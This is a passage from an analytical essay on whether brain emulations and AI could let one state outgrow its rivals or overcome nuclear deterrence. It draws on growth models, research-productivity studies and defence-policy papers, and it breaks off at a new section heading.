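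In the earlier example, AI doubled the overall pace but left 45% of the work as slow as before. Uploads running five times as fast as humans would raise the pace to more than seven times the original if that slow part were all human thinking, or to about three times if half of it were waiting for experiments. Either way, a state with both uploads and AI would move considerably faster than a rival with AI alone. The cost of uploads would limit this advantage to urgent work that very few people can do, and it would disappear once AI could do that work.

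A government might prefer uploads because it trusted a scientist it had known for years more than an AI system. The hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026 give it some reason for that preference. But a slightly inaccurate emulation might not be sane, and according to the essay, engineers can see much more of what happens inside an AI model. A government would need a long trial before it could trust either.

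Uploads would matter most if the world stopped developing AI but continued work on uploads. The speed limit Amodei wants would not be enough, because it would slow AI research without taking existing models away from anyone. A halt would have to last until the uploads were ready, which might take decades if it began before AI could do most of the neuroscience. A halt with a 1% chance of collapsing each month has about a 9% chance of lasting 20 years. If the halt began later, uploads might need only another year, and a halt with the same monthly risk would have an 89% chance of lasting that long. But by then rivals would have powerful AI that they could start using again as soon as they learnt about the uploads.

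The essay puts the chance that the world agrees to halt AI and also has a use for emulations at only about 1%. That figure is a guess, made with AI safety in mind rather than one state dominating the others. Governments frightened enough to halt AI would also want to inspect large data centres, where a state would have to run its uploads.

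## What growth models predict for the leading state

Anthropic's figures describe how fast one company improves one kind of product. To dominate the world, a state would also need its factories, power stations and armed forces to pull ahead. Economists have modelled what happens to a whole economy when workers can be copied. Their results range from hardly any change to output doubling every few weeks, depending on a few assumptions.

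### Workers that factories can make

A country today can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. If it doubles its machines without doubling its workers, it gets much less than twice the output. Hanson's main idea is that uploads remove this limit, because a factory that makes computers is also making workers.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will let someone copy her as long as the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware in return for part of its wages. Lenders keep funding copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest any such upload will accept, and a few willing uploads are enough to cause this. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Living workers would also earn less, but total wealth would rise, and anyone who owned shares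 in the lending firms could stop working and still get richer. Those shareholders could live anywhere, so a state that let foreigners lend to its uploads would grow faster, but its rivals would come to own part of the growth.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this into a standard growth model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Labour is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do human jobs, such as uploads. While computers are expensive, U is zero and labour grows only as fast as the population. Once a machine worker earns as much as the same hardware would earn doing ordinary computing, investors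 start buying machine workers, and the workforce grows as fast as they want it to.

Hanson chose cautious numbers: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, general technology improving by 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Output grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling in 16 years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling in 18 months. Raising the exponents by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If customers insist on human beings for some services, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

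The forecasts of output doubling in weeks are based partly on history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the economy began growing about 250 times as fast when people took up farming, and about 60 times as fast again when they industrialised. Another jump of that size, he writes, would make output double every week to a month instead of every 15 years. His figures imply three weeks to three months, and two jumps are very little to base a forecast on. His growth paper also cites a similar projection from 1998, whose median forecast that output would start doubling every year or two around 2025 was wrong, or at least early.

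*Brain emulation economies* (2015) predicts that output would double in "a month, week, or even faster" if factories could make both workers and the machines they use. The economy could then grow simply by making more of everything, and new inventions would add to that growth.

### What the speed depends on

Once uploads can do every job, the growth rate in Hanson's cautious model is

g = (a + (α + γ) × p) / (1 − α − β − γ),

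where a is the growth rate of general technology and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. His numbers give (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23, or about 45%. If computer prices halved every four years instead of two, growth would be 25%. If they stopped falling altogether, it would be 4.3%, the same as before uploads. So nearly all the speed in this model comes from cheaper computers, and a state that had the only uploads in the world would still need a chip industry that kept improving.

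Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production, and the results were much more extreme. Reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Nobody can measure an economy accurately enough to know whether its exponent is low enough for this, so this version is better evidence that explosive growth is possible than that it is likely.

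All of this growth requires cheap uploads, and the first ones would be expensive. On the earlier estimate, an hour of an upload's thinking costs 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. If the cost halves every two years, closing that gap takes nearly 11 years. A thousandfold improvement in the software would close it immediately. Without that improvement, the growth Hanson predicts would begin long after a one-year lead had ended.

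He assumes that firms can build any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out, and both simplifications make growth look faster than it would be. His faster forecasts also assume plentiful raw materials. He expects Earth to run short of materials and land eventually, but only after the new economy has grown enormously.

### Why each advance takes more researchers

Uploads could also raise output by inventing things. The usual equation for research is

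dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

A is again the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L now counts only researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, the rate less than doubles. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers will improve technology by a smaller percentage each year.

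The evidence suggests that φ is well below 1 in most industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. They estimate that research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year (The Register, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017). At that rate, the industry needs twice as many researchers every ten years to keep up the same pace.

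In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post about the paper, the writer objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips became about 32 million times as dense over the period, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. That's true, but a state comparing itself with a rival will care about ratios. If its chips were twice as good as the rival's in 1975 and are twice as good today, the extra transistors haven't increased its lead.

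Suppose the leading state has 1 million researchers and λ is 0.5, so that progress depends on the square root of their number. Hanson says in his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* that measurements have shown roughly this in some cases. Adding uploads equal to 1,000 researchers makes progress √1.001 times as fast, an increase of 0.05%. Over a year, the state gains about four hours of ordinary progress. Adding the equivalent of 4 million researchers, the most optimistic count of copies, makes progress √5 or about 2.2 times as fast, so a one-year lead brings about 2.2 years of ordinary progress. The 40-fold acceleration that would leave a rival four generations of weapons behind would take the equivalent of 1.6 billion researchers.

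The square root probably understates the progress from uploads that run fast. Researchers duplicate work mostly because they work at the same time without knowing each other's results. A scientist who thinks five times as fast can finish one idea before starting the next. So if every researcher in the state thought five times as fast and nobody had to wait for experiments, progress would be five times as fast. Adding 4 million researchers at normal speed would supply the same total hours of thought but make progress only 2.2 times as fast.

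Hanson would dispute even that. He points out that most innovation comes from people who make and use things, and only a small part from formal research. If formal research mattered as much as enthusiasts suppose, countries that spend heavily on it should grow much faster than others, and they don't. In the same post he guessed that ordinary AI was centuries away, which now looks badly wrong, but his argument about diminishing returns doesn't depend on that guess.

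### When thinking is no longer scarce

The research equation leaves out laboratories, and an economy of uploaded scientists would also need physical inputs. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". For uploaded scientists, that might be cell cultures, wind tunnels or electricity.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort F depends equally on researchers, L, and equipment, K:

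F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). Starting from one unit of each and adding only researchers gives these increases in effort:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 5 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 30 times | no limit |

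When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(½ + ½/L), the same as the earlier formula for a project that spends half its time waiting. The limit is again a doubling, unless the state also builds more equipment. The table also applies to a whole economy if L stands for workers and K for factories. Hanson's growth model belongs in the middle row, so he assumes that extra workers can always make up for missing factories, though at a falling rate.

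In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether information was replacing conventional inputs quickly enough for growth to take off, and concluded that a take-off was not near. His data come from before AI could do much research, so they are better evidence about ordinary computers than about copied scientists.

### How tightly computing holds research back

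Shulman expected an intelligence explosion to start with software, but even software researchers need computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this need would stop an explosion if the stock of hardware were fixed. If researchers can readily substitute for computing (σ above 1), progress keeps accelerating whenever λ + φ is more than 1, which is the condition for Shulman's ever-shorter doubling times in different symbols. If researchers are poor substitutes for computing (σ below 1), φ alone has to be more than 1. But if φ were that high, human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

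They then tried to measure σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper. When they counted computing in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. These data aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

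For uploads, the pessimistic version may be more accurate. Suppose a programmer finds a way to delete half the synapses in an uploaded physicist. To learn whether the upload is still a good physicist, the state has to run her for weeks on real problems, using chips that could have run another scientist. Testing some changes on a small piece of the brain first would help, but it might not reveal a subtle loss of judgement.

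More recently, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how much AI models would have to raise the productivity of AI research for progress to speed up without more people or hardware. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents, but that figure has been rising and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. If they are right, research at Anthropic could really have doubled in speed without an explosion having begun.

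*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done, so the tasks that only humans can do hold AI back. Uploads could do those tasks too, but the model leaves out the computing used for experiments, and uploads would need a lot of it.

People who expect an explosion have several replies. Whitfill and Wu mention that better researchers can get more out of each experiment by designing it carefully or by running a small version and extrapolating. Cunningham and colleagues add that a richer economy can pay for more computers, so a hardware shortage may not last. They also point out that the strength of the feedback can change over time. This matters for a state with a short lead, because even a burst of progress that ended after ten doublings of efficiency would cut the cost of running its uploads about a thousandfold.

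### Factories and energy

A state can copy a program in minutes, but building a factory takes much longer. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that growth in robots and factories will lag well behind growth in digital minds. AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years to double. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, making millions of them would take years.

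Energy may also limit how fast factories can multiply. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels has to collect enough energy to make the next factory and its panels. If that takes a year's worth of the panels' output, the number of factories can't double in less than about eight months, even if all the power goes into making more factories and panels. To double every month, the panels would have to generate that much energy in about six weeks. A state could use gas or nuclear power instead, but someone would have to build those plants too.

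### From a quarter of the world to nine-tenths

A state doesn't need explosive growth to outgrow its rivals, as long as it grows faster than they do for long enough. Take a state with 25% of world output, about the share of the United States. Its output is a third of everyone else's combined. At 90%, its output would be nine times everyone else's, so it has to grow 27-fold relative to the rest. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 27, about 3.3, divided by the difference in growth rates:

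| Growth of the leading state | Share of world output after one year | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year against 3% | 30% | 12 years |
| 45% a year against 4.3% (Hanson's cautious model) | 33% | 8 years |
| Doubles each year relative to the rest | 40% | 4 years 9 months |
| Doubles every three months relative to the rest | 84% | 14 months |
| Doubles every month relative to the rest | 99.9% | under 5 months |

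These growth rates are continuous and must stay constant throughout. The state's starting size matters little when growth is very fast. If output doubled every month, a small country with 0.5% of world output would need 11 months to reach 90%, compared with five for the large state. On Hanson's cautious numbers, even the large state would need to keep its monopoly for eight years.

Tom Davidson asked when a lead like this would keep growing by itself, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He was writing about AI, but his argument applies to any technology that lets a country turn output into more workers. More output buys more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy grows faster. He uses the equation

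Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts 1.5 times as large as another, and its equation reaches infinity after 30 years. The smaller country's does so after 45. After 27 years the first has grown tenfold and the second only two and a half times, so the first is now six times as large. Real growth would hit physical limits before then, but the gap would already have opened.

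This only works if the countries don't trade. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow like one economy, and a state with 25% of world output faces a bloc with 75%. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. If a state has an upload monopoly, its rivals can't start the same kind of growth until they have uploads too, so it needs to pass 50% before the monopoly ends. Starting from 25%, it has to triple relative to the rest, which in a year means doubling every seven and a half months. Davidson estimates that factories and machines would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that pace, a one-year lead would get the state to 40%, and it would need about 19 months to reach half.

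It would be even harder for a small upload project to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. He thought this unlikely, but later raised his estimate of its chances because a company with a lead would have time to improve its AI further before building its robots.

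### Trade and copying

No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and a state that cut itself off from trade would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A state that already had more than half of world output might accept this loss, since fast growth would soon make up for it. It might not have to stop trading, because it could get better terms by threatening to.

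Davidson takes the objection about copying more seriously. To prevent copying, the leading government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Those companies would want to use foreign factories and workers, so many of the new machines would be in other countries. He tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a bloc of allied countries might be more likely to manage this than one country.

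In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo repeated his earlier argument that copying can't keep up with a leader who moves fast enough. On that view, even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that rivals would have powerful AI of their own, which should speed up copying as much as invention.

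Rivals with only human engineers would probably struggle to keep up, as Kokotajlo says. In his example, though, the leader advances at 100 times the normal pace, while the detailed emulations considered earlier would think only five times as fast as people.

Davidson also argued that suppliers such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because they could wait six months and deal with the second country instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could buy the company, hack it or bribe its staff. But uploaded scientists would be no more cunning than the people they came from, so ASML would probably keep its bargaining power.

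If a country got far ahead, it might make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while its rivals were weak would stay ahead even after they caught up in technology. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would have strong reason to stop it.

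They might also be able to stop it much earlier. Davidson deliberately left war out of his analysis, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told him this was a serious omission. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't dictate terms to Russia because Russia has nuclear weapons.

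## Whether a research lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

North Korea is an even more extreme case than Russia of a poorer country protected by nuclear weapons. It has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but invading it would be far too dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He explains that in the past, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy cities without defeating the army first, so even a weak one can threaten an invader with more damage than conquest is worth.

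Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. Uploaded scientists could make a state much stronger, but they wouldn't make it care more about who governs Beijing than China's leaders do.

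Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could remove this capability by destroying the rival's whole arsenal, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. A state with uploads would have to do this to every nuclear power that refused to obey it, or be willing to suffer retaliation.

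### What a disarming strike would need

An attacker would have to succeed at several difficult tasks at once. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists them:

- stop the rival from launching its missiles as soon as its sensors detect the attack
- find and destroy every submarine that carries nuclear missiles
- find and destroy the missile trucks that Russia and China can scatter along their roads
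- hit each hardened silo almost directly
- shoot down whatever the rival still manages to launch
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all

Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy, who was interviewed with Lalwani, said that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, that seawater blocks radar, and that submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every one of the submarines.

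Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same chance *q* of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is q¹¹⁰, which is 33% when q is 99% and 90% when q is 99.9%. Missile defence could make up for a few failures, but if one surviving submarine fired 100 warheads, a defence that stopped 95% of them would let about five through.

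In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. One wrong assumption about the sensors could leave every submarine intact, and the attacker couldn't discover the mistake beforehand because it can't rehearse on the rival's real forces, so Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might more readily believe a physicist he had known for years, but her upload couldn't test the system either, and agreement from twenty copies of her would add little.

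Disabling the command networks looks easier, but Fearon points out that the effect would be temporary. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the networks recovered.

### The case that faster science could do it

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the ordinary rate. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already have reached the level otherwise expected 50 years after that submarine retires.

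The example relies on ten years of acceleration. With a one-year lead at the same pace, the first state would make ten years of progress while its rival made one. By these figures, the last Columbia-class submarine would retire in about 2080, so its designers must already plan for about 40 years of improvements in sensors. Uploads that thought five times as fast as people couldn't accelerate research tenfold through speed alone, and trials at sea would slow the work further.

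Superconducting detectors could plausibly find submarines, because a steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and superconductors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. But they have to be kept very cold. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is starting to help the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A breakthrough could let navies spread detectors over large areas of sea. Uploaded physicists could work on the theory of such materials at full speed, but somebody would still have to make the samples.

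Pimpale describes a system for finding and destroying a rival's weapons. Radar satellites would look for missile trucks and for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers would search for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow each one. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would intercept any missiles that survived. He suggests that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands, a toll he thinks some governments would accept.

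Pimpale thinks cost has prevented all this more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He expects AI to do most of the engineering and paperwork by the mid-2030s and to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000 each, which would reverse the ratio.

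But that would be a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make an interceptor cost as much as the missile it stopped, and even that looks hard to achieve, judging by the company accounts he cites. At two American rocket firms, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If both became free, the state would still have to make production three to five times cheaper to reduce the total tenfold.

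The argument is weaker still for uploads. Pimpale's savings come from cheap mental labour, but by the earlier estimate an hour of an upload's thinking costs 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. A few uploads might invent a cheaper interceptor, but the state would need AI for the routine engineering, and its rivals would have AI too.

### What rivals could do to keep their deterrent

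A rival without uploads could still make a disarming strike harder. It can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or deploy decoys, which cost much less than missiles. Fearon mentions a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of navies. They could also choose their submarines' routes by tossing coins, so that no scientist could predict them.

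Even a perfect missile shield might not make the leading state safe, because its rivals might deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, much as smugglers bring in drugs, though it would be frightening for peace to depend on weapons hidden in foreign cities.

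Uploads could work on breaking codes at full speed. Secret research can produce major mathematical discoveries: British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, years before anyone published it. However, a rival could disconnect its nuclear command systems from other networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If the tables are truly random and nobody steals or reuses them, no mathematician can break the codes.

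In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney considers even artificial superintelligence (ASI) unlikely to disarm a nuclear power completely. Tiny drones might block missile launchers with small explosions, for example, but he expects that dozens of warheads could survive and that the rival would probably launch them. Disarming a rival would be even harder for uploads, which would be no cleverer than the people they were copied from.

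Winter-Levy cites a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But he acknowledges that an attacker might get a temporary opportunity. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States never tried to use this ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which still had its other missiles.

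### From a design to a working weapon

Uploads would help most with designing a weapon, which is only one of several stages in developing and deploying it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new system for finding submarines normally takes two years to design, three to test at sea, four to build and one to train its crews. Uploads thinking five times as fast as people would cut the design stage to about five months and the whole programme from ten years to 8.4. To finish within a one-year lead, the state would also have to test, build and train more than 13 times as fast as usual.

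The state might still get the system years before its rival had one. But the rival would need only decoys, new routes and more hidden missiles to counter it, and would have most of those 8.4 years to prepare them. It would probably notice thousands of new satellites. Fearon adds that people with conflicting interests have to make thousands of small decisions before an armed force can use a new weapon well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that advances are no use to an organization that can't absorb them.

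Software offers a much faster route. The state already has sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, and uploads might find a better way to combine their data without building anything. Most of this work is mathematics, and the rival wouldn't see it happening. This seems the most likely way for a short lead to become dangerous, but better software can't recover a signal the sensors never picked up. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, argues that no possible computer could combine such data well enough for a disarming strike. Even if he's wrong, the state would need enough weapons within reach to destroy every target it had found before any of them moved.

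### A state that could replace its dead

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman imagines a state that could accept retaliation. In his scenario, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are self-interested individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death. For members of a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than the routine deletions of a working day, because the group could make new copies of them "as new hardware is constructed".

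Such a state would have an advantage even if it never went to war, because in Fearon's auction it could accept far more nuclear risk than a rival whose citizens had only one life each.

But dead uploads are easy to replace with copies only if there is hardware to run the copies on. A state with enough chips to run 200 uploads could run only 20 after losing 90% of its chips. Making more chips would require chip factories, power stations and ASML's lithography machines. Shulman expects the victor to build its new hardware from the spoils of war, but in his example the first strike has already destroyed the country that would supply them.

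An economy reduced to a tenth of its former size must double about 3.3 times to recover. If output doubles every month, that takes a little over three months. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's cautious model, it takes five years, and at today's growth rate, about fifty. These figures assume that the surviving tenth still works normally, which it might not if the retaliation had destroyed the only factory that made some essential part.

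A rival that knew what it was facing would also aim at the computers. Delaney writes that a small number of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics and the power grid over a very wide area and set AI development back by years. Uploads would stop as soon as they lost power, whereas people can live without it for a while. Backups in a vault would survive, but nobody could run them until the power was restored and the chips were replaced. The first few hundred uploads would probably run in a handful of data centres, so a few surviving warheads might stop all of them.

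The first state to upload its scientists would still have many biological citizens with no backups. If it had 300 million people, the retaliation in Shulman's example would permanently kill 270 million of them, probably including most of the officials who had planned the attack. His argument fits a later world in which nearly everyone is an upload. A dictator who had himself uploaded and kept copies in several bunkers might be a danger much sooner, since he could expect to survive his country's destruction.

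### What rivals might do first

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will not let one state develop superintelligence alone. Delaney explains their idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power holds back because the others would otherwise sabotage its project or bomb its data centres.

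He gives 70% to the claim that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and 60% to the claim that China would then delay the American project by at least six months. If both are true, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the full prediction a probability of about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply a substantial chance that a rival would do nothing, or would act and start a war.

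The milder forms of sabotage include hacking a data centre and secretly paying criminals to cut its cables. The more severe forms are assassinations, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. Delaney expects China to start with the mild ones, partly because they leave time to negotiate. A six-month delay would halve a one-year lead if the rival kept working on its own uploads.

An upload project would be easiest to sabotage during the scan, because the state couldn't replace brain tissue that an agent destroyed. Once the first upload worked and the state had stored copies in several places, a rival could no longer destroy the upload and would have to attack the chips that ran it. So a rival that wanted to stop the project would do best to act early, when it would be least sure that the project would succeed.

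Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. The race is worth winning only if the winner can overcome nuclear deterrence, and in that case its rivals have good reason to attack before it finishes. The leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is coming, don't know how close it is, or think they might win themselves. The first two are more likely if the leader is working on uploads than if it is building superintelligence, because hardly any government follows brain emulation. The leader would lose that protection as soon as rivals noticed the microscopes or the missing scientists.

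How rivals respond will depend more on what they believe about the uploads than on what the uploads can do, a point Karl Mueller makes about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government could start a war for fear of a disarming strike that was never possible, or ignore a real danger because its experts thought uploads were science fiction. Mueller also thinks China might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and use them better. Copying would appeal to a rival that thought it had time.

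Pruet and colleagues distinguish advantages that grow gradually from those that arrive abruptly. A state that falls behind gradually loses more by attacking than by waiting, but attacking first may look like the lesser evil when a decisive advantage arrives abruptly. The first 200 uploads would be a gradual change, since they would add little to the world's research. A thousandfold improvement in their software would be abrupt, and rivals couldn't see it because it would happen inside computers. A nervous rival might therefore attack at the first sign of a working upload, before the dangerous stage had begun.

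The rival might cut off the project's supply of new chips instead of attacking it. The historian Niall Ferguson suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that China's most obvious response to an American lead in AI would be to take control of Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips come from. China might start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports, leaving the United States to decide whether to fight. Losing those chips would prevent a state from expanding its data centres, but would do little about uploads it was already running. If Hanson is right that software gains come easily at first, the state might not need new chips during its lead.

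Katzke and Futerman still think rivals can agree to hold back. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather not race if the other doesn't, but will race if the other does. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and being left behind at 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone is worth more than 10, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and an agreement is much harder to keep.

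These numbers are only an illustration, but a lot depends on what a state thinks it would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner of a race for superintelligence would probably lose too, because the race could start a war, the state could lose control of its AI, or whoever controlled the AI could take over the government. A state might worry less about losing control of uploaded scientists it had known as people, so it might find a race for uploads more tempting.

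### What a leader would do with its lead

Most governments would probably not start a nuclear war to keep a technological lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what a country would then gain by being first. Suppose the United States builds human-level AI a year before China. China learns that it can be done and starts its own crash programme. The United States could hack China's projects, try to get the United Nations to approve air strikes on them, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. Gwern complains that people who want to win the race seldom say which of these they have in mind, or why a real government would do it.

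People who want uploading to come first should answer the same question. Even at the growth rate in Hanson's cautious model, one year of growth wouldn't give the leader a large advantage.

Sabotage would do more to extend the lead. The leader could try to corrupt rivals' scans or keep them from buying microscopes, and each year of delay would give its own uploads more time for research. But it would have to keep sabotaging every rival for as long as it wanted the monopoly, and those with nuclear weapons could threaten to treat each act as an attack.

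The leader could also offer to share the technology in return for inspections and limits on new weapons. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign a treaty that benefited only the state that was behind. A leader that expected to lose its monopoly in a year would have more reason to sign, because its offer would lose value as its rivals got closer to having their own uploads. If it didn't dare to use its lead, it might also gain more from a good settlement than from a year of supremacy.

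Even a state that was sure of winning might decide not to fight. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it do so with almost no losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose some of its cities, as well as the trade and growth that a war would interrupt.

### Power short of war

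Cyberattacks might let a state use a research lead without starting a nuclear war. Ferguson describes how Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. Uploaded experts might find different flaws, and a state that could shut down its rival's military communications while protecting its own would have a large advantage in a conventional battle. Fearon isn't sure that anyone could do this without the rival noticing beforehand. Ferguson thinks such a lead could frighten China into acting first, which is very different from making it obey.

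Damage to a rival's banks or power grid wouldn't overcome deterrence either. If the leader demanded something the rival considered vital, the rival could answer with nuclear threats, just as it could answer a threat of bombing. The leader could expect to get its way more often on smaller matters, such as a disputed island or access to a market, where a nuclear threat would be hard to believe.

Economic power could give a state wider influence. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country that quietly worked out fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy. Countries without nuclear weapons would find it very hard to refuse such a supplier. Uploads might help invent such products, but selling them in large numbers would take much longer than a year.

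Over a longer period, wealth could also weaken deterrence. Even if each interceptor cost $10 million and each missile $1 million, a state with nine times the output of everyone else combined could build almost one interceptor for every missile its rivals built, while spending the same share of its income as they did. But it would need years to reach that size, and its rivals could use those years to build torpedoes, decoys and hidden bombs that the interceptors couldn't stop.

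## What past technological leads gained and how long they lasted

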